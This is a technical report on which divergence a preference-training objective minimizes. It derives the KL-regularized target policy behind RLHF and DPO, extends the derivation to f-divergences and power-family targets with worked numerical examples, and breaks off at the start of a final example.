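# Which divergence a preference objective minimizes, and the target distribution it implies

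## Preferences, policies and divergences: the background

A preference objective is the function that developers optimize when they train a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so this training amounts to moving one probability distribution toward another. The target distribution is the one that would score best on the objective if the model could represent any distribution. A divergence measures how far the model is from the target, and is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ. Developers can choose from many divergences, and which one they use, and at what point in the procedure, affects how varied the trained model's responses are and whether it still produces rare but legitimate answers.

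The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The model in training is the policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. Nobody observes rewards directly, so they must be inferred from which of two responses people prefer.

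### From judgements to rewards

In the usual setup, a labeler reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common five-point scale, which runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, which some early work used. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength as a margin in the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Because the labeler only compares the two responses, the winner may still be wrong. Labelers' biases, such as a taste for long or heavily formatted answers, also affect the data. Many "human preference" datasets actually contain models' verdicts, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's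 costs less than a cent.

The standard route from these choices to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it assumes that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

where $\succ$ means "beats" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose three responses have rewards $\log 6$, $\log 3$ and $0$. The exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the best response beats the middle one in 6 of 9 comparisons and the worst one in 6 of 7. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, give a reading of the formula in terms of noise. Each response's reward picks up a random disturbance from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve from the statistics of extremes), and the labeler picks whichever total is larger. The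 difference between two such disturbances follows a logistic distribution, which is where $\sigma$ comes from.

To fit the rewards, developers take a language model, give it a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, with $y_w$ the winner of each pair and $y_l$ the loser. Only the difference matters. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction at all, so comparisons can never pin down the absolute level. This looks like a nuisance and turns out to be very convenient, because any awkward term that is the same for all responses to a prompt drops out of the loss.

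With more than two options on the table, the matching assumption is the Plackett–Luce model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) writes the chance that a labeler puts response $y$ first, out of a set $S$, as

$$P(y \text{ first} \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

For the three responses above, this gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A full ranking repeats the choice, removing the chosen response each time, so the order best, middle, worst has probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method DPO, notes.

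Now let $S$ be the set of all possible responses. The right-hand side is then a probability distribution over responses, so it can serve as a policy, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies it as the policy that aligns with the Plackett–Luce model. A policy is preference matching if it gives each response the probability with which people would choose it.

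Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, a property that *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) calls Luce's axiom of choice. If we add a close paraphrase of the best response, with the same reward, the weights become 6, 6, 3 and 1, and the two versions together receive 75% of the choices instead of 60%. People would more plausibly split the original 60% between the two versions. Nearly every answer a language model can give has many paraphrases, so "the proportions in which people prefer responses" is less well defined than the formula suggests.

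### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the fitted reward to work. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then have the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

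The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with strength $\beta$, keeps the policy near the reference. This is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and optimizing hard against it produces responses that read badly despite their high scores.

Direct methods such as DPO skip the separate reward model. For the objective above, the optimal policy and the reward determine each other up to a constant per prompt, so DPO substitutes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training is then supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, with no text generation. The substituted expression is the policy's implicit reward. The function that produces it from the policy's probabilities, here a log, is the link function, which later methods replace.

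### f-divergences and the α family

KL is one member of a large class. For any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ (and strictly convex around 1), the f-divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_f(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right].$$

The divergence is the average of $f(u)$ under $q$, where $u = p/q$ is the ratio at each response. The ratio averages to 1 under $q$, and for a convex function the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average, so the divergence is never below $f(1)=0$. Since $u-1$ averages to 0 under $q$, adding any multiple of it to $f$ shifts the derivative $f'$ by a constant but leaves the divergence unchanged.

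In the table, $p=\pi$ and $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the formulas are those Wang and colleagues list. The derivative $f'$ has its own column because it becomes the link function when $D_f$ replaces KL in the objective.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f'(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $u\log u$ | $\log u + 1$ |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ | $-\log u$ | $-1/u$ |
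| Jensen–Shannon (times 2) | $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $2(u-1)$ |
| α family, $\alpha\neq 0,1$ | $\dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}-(1-\alpha)u-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$ | $\dfrac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$ |

Jensen–Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it sits outside the α family. The other rows all belong to it. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives $f'(u)=u-1$, half the chi-squared entry. Setting $\alpha=1$ in the derivative gives $1-1/u$, which is forward KL plus a harmless constant. At $\alpha=0$ the formula reads 0/0, so one has to take a limit. Write the power as an exponential and expand it:

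$$u^{-\alpha} = e^{-\alpha\log u} = 1-\alpha\log u+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2(\log u)^2-\dots$$

$$\frac{1-u^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} = \log u-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\log u)^2+\dots \;\longrightarrow\; \log u \quad\text{as } \alpha\to 0.$$

So the log in DPO is the $\alpha=0$ case of a power function, and a small nonzero $\alpha$ bends it slightly.

If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference does, then $u=10$, and $f'$ is 9 at $\alpha=-1$, about 2.3 at $\alpha=0$, and 0.9 at $\alpha=1$. For a response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the values are −0.9, −2.3 and −9. The log ($\alpha=0$) gives a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall the same magnitude, while chi-squared ($\alpha=-1$) reacts more strongly to probabilities that grow and forward KL ($\alpha=1$) to those that shrink.

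### Conventions, which differ from paper to paper

Authors number this family inconsistently, as Minka (2005) already remarked in *Divergence measures and message passing*. Minka puts reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1, as do Wang and colleagues. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reverse the scale, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1, so a value $a$ in their work corresponds to $\alpha=1-a$. Without this conversion, a value of 0.9 taken from one convention and used in the other gives a divergence close to the wrong KL.

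Shun-ichi Amari's older numbering puts the two KL directions at −1 and +1, as *AMiD* (2025) explains. In the version given in *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021), with the policy as the first argument, Amari's parameter $a$ converts to $\alpha=(1-a)/2$. The same paper shows that the Rényi divergence of order $\rho=1-\alpha$ is a monotonic function of $\sum_y p^{\rho}q^{1-\rho}$, the sum on which the whole family is based. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) mixes two numberings in one table row, where the ratio has exponent $\alpha$ in the integral and $1-\alpha$ in the generator $f$.

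The meanings of the names also vary between sources, as those of the numbers do. *The Choice of Divergence* includes a note that it uses "forward" and "reverse" in the opposite sense to Wikipedia. Minka uses "chi-squared" for $\alpha=2$, which has the approximating distribution in the denominator, while the chi-squared in the table above has the reference there.

In this report, reverse KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\text{other})$ and forward KL is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{other}\Vert\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and the other distribution may be the reference or a target. Reverse KL is $\alpha=0$, forward KL is $\alpha=1$, and chi-squared is $\alpha=-1$ up to scale. Values of $\alpha$ from papers that number the divergences differently have been converted to this convention.

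### One Gaussian, two peaks

The textbook picture of what the direction of KL does comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Let the target $p$ be an even mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and +4, and let $\pi$ be a single Gaussian. No single Gaussian can match two peaks, so every fit is a compromise. There are two obvious candidates, one that sits on the right-hand peak and one that stretches across both:

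| Single Gaussian $\pi$ | Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert p)$ | Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.72 |

Reverse KL averages the log ratio of $\pi$ to the target over samples from $\pi$. The fitted curve sits on the right-hand peak and is twice as high as the target almost everywhere it has mass, so the divergence is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Missing the left-hand peak adds nothing to this, because samples from $\pi$ almost never fall there. A curve stretched across both peaks has a higher divergence, because many of its samples fall between them, where the target has almost no mass. A fit that covers only part of the target, like the first one, is called mode-seeking.

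Forward KL averages under the target. Half of the target's mass lies around eight standard deviations from the centre of the one-peak fit, so the divergence rises to 15.3. The best Gaussian under forward KL has the same mean and variance as the target, here 0 and 17. This fit is mass-covering, meaning that it places some probability wherever the target has some. However, its density peaks at zero, where it is about 700 times the target's. If the points were responses from a language model, the fitted model would often produce responses that are very unlikely under the target.

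Minka repeated the exercise across the whole $\alpha$ family, using a distribution with one tall, narrow peak and one short, wide peak. The best single Gaussian changed smoothly with $\alpha$, and fastest around 0.5. At large negative values of $\alpha$, it covered the peak with the most mass, which need not be the highest. Between 0 and 1, the fits tended to cover several peaks but ignored any far from most of the mass.

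All of this depends on the Gaussian being too inflexible to match the target $p$. If the policy could equal $p$ exactly, doing so would bring both KL directions to zero, and the choice between them would not change the optimum. Language models are far more flexible than a Gaussian and already have many peaks, and Lambert warns that intuition from the one-peak case can then be misleading.

### Where a divergence enters

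A divergence can enter preference training as a regularizer, as a fitting divergence, or through the pairwise loss. Papers readily switch between these roles, but a claim that holds for one may fail for another.

The regularizer is the penalty $\beta D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ inside the objective. Replacing it changes the target distribution, because a different distribution then maximizes the objective. Wang and colleagues vary the divergence $D$ in this penalty.

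The fitting divergence measures the distance between the policy and a fixed target. Kruszewski and colleagues take as their target the original model's distribution with the incorrect answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. They then try different divergences for training the policy toward it. While the target stays the same, the choice of divergence affects the path the policy takes during training and the compromise it reaches when it cannot match the target exactly.

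The Gaussian picture describes fitting one distribution to another. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of picture to motivate new regularizers, but it does not apply to regularization without further argument. When the divergence is a regularizer, the policy is not being fitted to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the reward continually pushes it away. Their conclusion that reverse KL reduces diversity may still be right, but it needs other support.

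For each pair of responses, the pairwise loss compares two binary-choice probabilities: the share of people who choose $y_1$ and the share that the policy's implicit reward predicts. In DPO and its relatives, training computes only this comparison. The regularizer appears in it as the link function, and training never measures the policy's distance from the target. The name "DPO with forward KL" therefore specifies the regularizer but not which divergence from the target, if any, training reduces.

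## The target behind the standard log reward

In the standard RLHF objective, the regularizer and the fitting divergence are both reverse KL, but they measure distance from different distributions. A short derivation proves this and gives the target distribution.

### Deriving the target

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

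Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators, added up over all responses, do not sum to 1. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

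$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Now $\pi^*$ is a proper distribution, and putting $Z\pi^*(y)$ in place of the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the one best policy, and $\beta\log Z$ is the highest score any policy can reach. Dymetman (2026) states in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the argument requires a positive $\beta$ and a reward with an upper bound. If training can reach only some policies, the best of those is the one with the lowest reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

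Take the three responses with rewards $\log 6$, $\log 3$ and 0, and suppose the reference policy gives them probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, so it starts out favouring the worst one. At $\beta=1$ the weights $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r}$ are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, and $Z=2.1$. The targets at several values of $\beta$ are:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Target, $\beta=10$ | 11% | 32% | 57% |
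| Target, $\beta=1$ | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Target, $\beta=0.5$ | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Target, $\beta=0.1$ | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.00001% |

At $\beta=1$ the target scores $\log 2.1\approx 0.74$. The untrained reference has no penalty, so it scores its average reward, 0.51. A policy that always gives the best response gets a reward of $\log 6\approx 1.79$ but a penalty of $\log 10\approx 2.30$, so it scores −0.51, lower than the untrained reference. In both cases, the gap below the target's score is exactly the policy's reverse KL to the target.

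The identity also relates the gradients used in training. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that the gradient of $J$ is $-\beta$ times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, because $\beta\log Z$ is constant. They also prove that if the penalty is instead the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, the objective's gradient is in general not that of a forward KL to any fixed target.

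### Distribution matching and Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ predates this interpretation. KL-penalized objectives come from optimal control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it when they applied the penalty to language models in 2019. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) gave the proof through reverse KL in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, which compares two traditions. In reward maximization, developers score responses and train the model to raise the score. In distribution matching, they specify the distribution they want and fit the model to it. KL-penalized training belongs to both traditions, because maximizing the penalized reward also fits the model to an implicit target distribution.

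The reward behind this implicit target scores one response at a time, so it cannot encode a requirement on the distribution as a whole, such as that half of all generated texts mention women. Developers can include such a requirement by writing down the target explicitly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In one of their examples, $r(y)$ is the log of the probability that response $y$ is inoffensive. At $\beta=1$, the target $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)}/Z$ is then the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are inoffensive.

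Other values of $\beta$ raise that probability to the power $1/\beta$, as if a checker had examined the response $1/\beta$ times independently and passed it every time. Suppose the checker passes one response 90% of the time and another 80%. A single pass favours the first by 1.125 to 1, and a hundred passes in a row ($\beta=0.01$) favour it by about 130,000 to 1. When $\beta$ is large, the strong penalty amounts to a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it.

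Statisticians call the fitting half of this variational inference. To approximate a posterior they cannot sample from, they fit a distribution they can sample from by minimizing the reverse KL from it to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a target from its approximation. Training can fail because the target doesn't capture what people want or because the policy ends up far from the target. They concede that the view doesn't explain some regularities, such as Bai and colleagues' finding that expected reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL from the reference during RLHF.

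In practice, a trained model also may not match $\pi^*$. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set KL distance from the reference. A run that stops early moves toward the target but may not get close to it.

### From the target to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ for a language model directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* gets around the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead. Write $u^*(x,y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of target to reference, with the prompt $x$ back in the notation because $Z$ differs from prompt to prompt. Taking logs and rearranging then gives

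$$r(x,y)=\beta\log u^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the log link. The second is still out of reach, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. So $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log u^*(x,y_1)-\beta\log u^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

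The three-response example confirms this. At $\beta=1$, the target multiplies the reference probability of the best response by 6/2.1 and that of the middle one by 3/2.1. The ratio of these factors is 2, whatever $Z$ is, and $\sigma(\log 2)=2/3$, which matches the 6 wins in 9 implied by the rewards.

The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ in each ratio, and to choose it so that the observed choices become as likely as possible. With $y_w$ and $y_l$ again the winner and loser, this means minimizing

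$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* contains a proof that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Adding the same amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and the sum $Z$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the target stays the same. Rewards that differ only by such a shift therefore form a group that predicts the same choices and has the same optimal policy. The log link represents each group by one member, $r-\beta\log Z$. In the example at $\beta=1$, this subtracts 0.74 from each reward. The worst response then has an implicit reward of −0.74, which is negative because the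 response is less likely under the target than under the reference.

Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is scaled by a weight $\beta\,\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's. This weight is close to $\beta$ when the policy ranks the loser far above the winner, and close to zero when it ranks the winner far above the loser. Without the weight, training could make the model's text degenerate.

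Only $\pi^*$ reproduces the Bradley–Terry probability of every possible pair. A real dataset covers a tiny share of those pairs, so policies far from $\pi^*$ can fit it as well as $\pi^*$ does.

### How the target divides probability

$Z$ also cancels when we compare two responses under the target itself:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

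GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis of diversity on this ratio rule, which is exact and requires only the reference policy and the reward.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target at $\beta=1$ makes the higher-reward response 1.1 times as likely as the other. The factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$ (their paper prints $2.6\times10^{43}$).

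A gap of 0.1 can be a very slight preference. If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry fit, it means that people choose the better response in 52.5% of comparisons. For such rewards, we can write the ratio rule directly in terms of people's choices:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

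At $\beta=0.1$, a preference of 2 to 1 multiplies the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities by $2^{10}=1024$. The same exponent amplifies errors in the reward model, so at small $\beta$ a difference that is only noise can almost entirely determine the target.

An entropy bonus of strength $\eta$, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, makes the optimum proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$. The bonus flattens the reference and divides rewards by $\beta+\eta$ instead of $\beta$, so the optimum depends less sharply on reward, but the dependence is still exponential.

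When the reference probabilities differ too, the two terms of the ratio rule can pull in opposite directions. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy over 100 tokens and a reward with two peaks, at 0.75 and 1.0. The log-probabilities of the peaks under the reference are about −4.05 and −5.95, so the lower peak starts out 6.7 times as likely. The two are equally likely under the target when

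$$\beta=\frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05+5.95}\approx 0.13.$$

On either side of that value, the rule gives:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the higher-reward peak relative to the other, under the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about $10^{10}$ |

They then trained the toy policy from a uniform start for 3,000 gradient steps, and its preference did switch between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. But tuning $\beta$ is a poor way to get both peaks, because each pair of responses has its own break-even value. With three or more good responses, usually no single $\beta$ makes them all equally likely. Their remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards instead.

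### When rewards are equal

If two responses have the same reward, the second term of the ratio rule is zero and $\beta$ drops out. This is normal in mathematics or coding, where an automatic checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. If the reference makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, the target keeps that ratio at every $\beta$, though both answers may become more likely at the expense of wrong ones.

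With 0/1 rewards, $\beta$ controls only how much probability goes to correct answers overall. If a share $A$ of the reference policy's answers is correct, the share under the target is

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Dymetman uses this to show that a value of $\beta$ means little by itself. A target with 90% correct answers requires $\beta\approx0.228$ if the reference is right 10% of the time, and $\beta\approx0.455$ if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, $\beta$ has to be infinite, because any finite value would raise the share of correct answers.

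With 0/1 scores, $\mu$ goes to 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero, and the target becomes the reference with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. Kruszewski and colleagues chose this distribution as an explicit target. With graded scores, a very small $\beta$ instead concentrates the target on the top-scoring response.

Whether that filter counts as a loss of diversity depends on what one compares it with. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, and by that standard a reference with one dominant solution produces a collapsed target. Dymetman treats the same filtered distribution as the ideal because it is the closest fully correct distribution to the original model. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether the reference policy's proportions should be kept. In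 either case, the target cannot add responses that the reference lacks. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) likewise note that a method whose target has the same exponential form can only preserve or reweight modes that the frozen reference already contains.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

Different papers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a corollary that the regularized optimum cannot collapse to a few responses, because it gives nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the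 reference.

The corollary's premise is true, since $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive, but its conclusion is too strong, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never be sampled in practice. How much of the reference's variety the target keeps depends on how large the reward gaps are compared with $\beta$, and on whether differences in the reference offset them. The target keeps much of that variety when the gaps are about the same size as $\beta$, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley expect, but hardly any when they are a hundred times larger.

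With graded rewards and $\beta=0.001$, the target $\pi^*$ itself gives almost all its probability to the top-scoring response. A policy that matched $\pi^*$ exactly would do the same, whichever direction of KL developers had used to fit it, so the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL does not contribute to this concentration.

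## How a power-family reward changes the target

The target concentrates at small $\beta$ because it depends exponentially on reward, and the exponential comes from the log in the KL penalty. Another f-divergence has a different derivative, so it replaces the exponential with a different function. Wang and colleagues worked this out for preference training and called their method f-DPO.

### From the penalty to the link function

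Fix one prompt again and write $u(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The objective is now

$$J_f(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\big(u(y)\big).$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, and none may be negative. Constrained optimization gives each requirement a multiplier: one number $\lambda$ for the sum, and one number $a(y)\ge 0$ for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

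$$r(y)-\beta f'\big(u(y)\big)-\lambda+a(y)=0.$$

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the optimum must satisfy, add that $a(y)\pi(y)=0$. So $a(y)$ can be nonzero only for a response with no probability at all. Every other response obeys

$$\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)=r(y)-\lambda.$$

The left side is the marginal penalty for giving $y$ more probability. If $f'(1)=0$, responses with rewards above $\lambda$ gain probability relative to the reference, and those with rewards below $\lambda$ lose probability.

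Rearranged, the condition says that the reward is $\beta f'(u)+\lambda$. Both responses in a pair share the same $\lambda$, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model just as $\beta\log Z$ did, and $f'$ becomes the link function. The f-DPO loss is therefore the DPO loss with $f'$ in place of the log:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l)\big).$$

This works only if every $a(y)$ is zero, because $a(y)$ differs between responses and would not cancel. Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring that $f'$ be invertible and undefined at zero, and that the reference give every response some probability. For reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the slope $f'(u)$ goes to minus infinity as $u$ approaches 0. The penalty therefore falls at an unbounded rate as a response's probability rises from zero, so the optimum gives every response some probability.

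Chi-squared fails the test because its slope at zero is finite ($-2$). A response with a low enough reward gets zero probability, so its reward can't be recovered from the policy. Total variation, half the sum of absolute differences in probability, also fails. Its slope is $-\tfrac12$ for every $u$ below 1 and $+\tfrac12$ for every $u$ above, so as a link function it could represent only two levels of reward. The condition rules out only the DPO-style loss. A chi-squared penalty still has a well-defined target, which reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model can optimize toward.

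Wang and colleagues also give a first version of the optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(f')^{-1}(r/\beta)$ divided by a normalizer $Z$, which is correct only for reverse KL. For other divergences, adding 10 to every reward would change the resulting distribution, even though this raises every policy's score by 10 and so cannot change which policy is best. The version with $\lambda$, which their theorem is based on, doesn't have this problem because $\lambda$ also rises by 10.

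### The power-law target

For the α family, $f'(u)=(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$. Solving the condition for $u$ gives the target:

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1-\frac{\alpha\,(r(y)-\lambda)}{\beta}\right]^{-1/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha\to0$, the power becomes $e^{(r-\lambda)/\beta}$ and $\lambda$ becomes $\beta\log Z$, so $\lambda$ factors out as the familiar normalizer, $e^{-\lambda/\beta}=1/Z$. At any other $\alpha$, $\lambda$ stays inside the bracket and must be chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Their sum decreases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search finds the right value.

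At $\alpha=1$, $\lambda$ is the average reward under the target. At $\alpha=-1$, it is the average reward under the reference policy, as long as no response's target probability has hit zero.

The formula has a precursor in robot control. In *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) rewarded a policy for its Tsallis entropy, a power-function version of ordinary entropy with an index $q=1-\alpha$. Their optimal policies match the formula with a uniform reference, up to a rescaling of the reward. They found a closed form for the constant inside the bracket only at $q=1$, $q=2$ and the limit of infinite $q$. At $q=2$ ($\alpha=-1$), the optimal policy gives the worst actions zero probability.

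The main cases are:

| $\alpha$ | $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | As reward falls | As reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | $\beta/(\Lambda-r)$, with $\Lambda=\lambda+\beta$ | falls like 1/distance from $\Lambda$ | grows without limit near $\Lambda$ |
| 0.5 | $[1-(r-\lambda)/2\beta]^{-2}$ | falls like 1/distance² from $\lambda+2\beta$ | grows without limit near $\lambda+2\beta$ |
| 0 (reverse KL) | $e^{(r-\lambda)/\beta}$ | falls exponentially | grows exponentially |
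| −1 (chi-squared) | $1+(r-\lambda)/\beta$, or 0 if that is negative | exactly zero below $\lambda-\beta$ | grows linearly |

At positive $\alpha$ the bracket must stay positive, so every reward has to lie below $\lambda+\beta/\alpha$. The search for $\lambda$ ensures this by raising the bound above the highest reward. At negative $\alpha$, responses with rewards at or below $\lambda-\beta/|\alpha|$ get zero probability.

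A heavy lower tail can leave low-reward responses with much more probability. Take two responses that lie 1 and 2 units of reward below $\Lambda$ and are equally likely under the reference. At $\alpha=1$ the better one is twice as likely under the target for any $\beta$, but at $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000 times as likely.

### Three responses, four divergences

Let the reference probabilities be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Take $\beta=0.5$.

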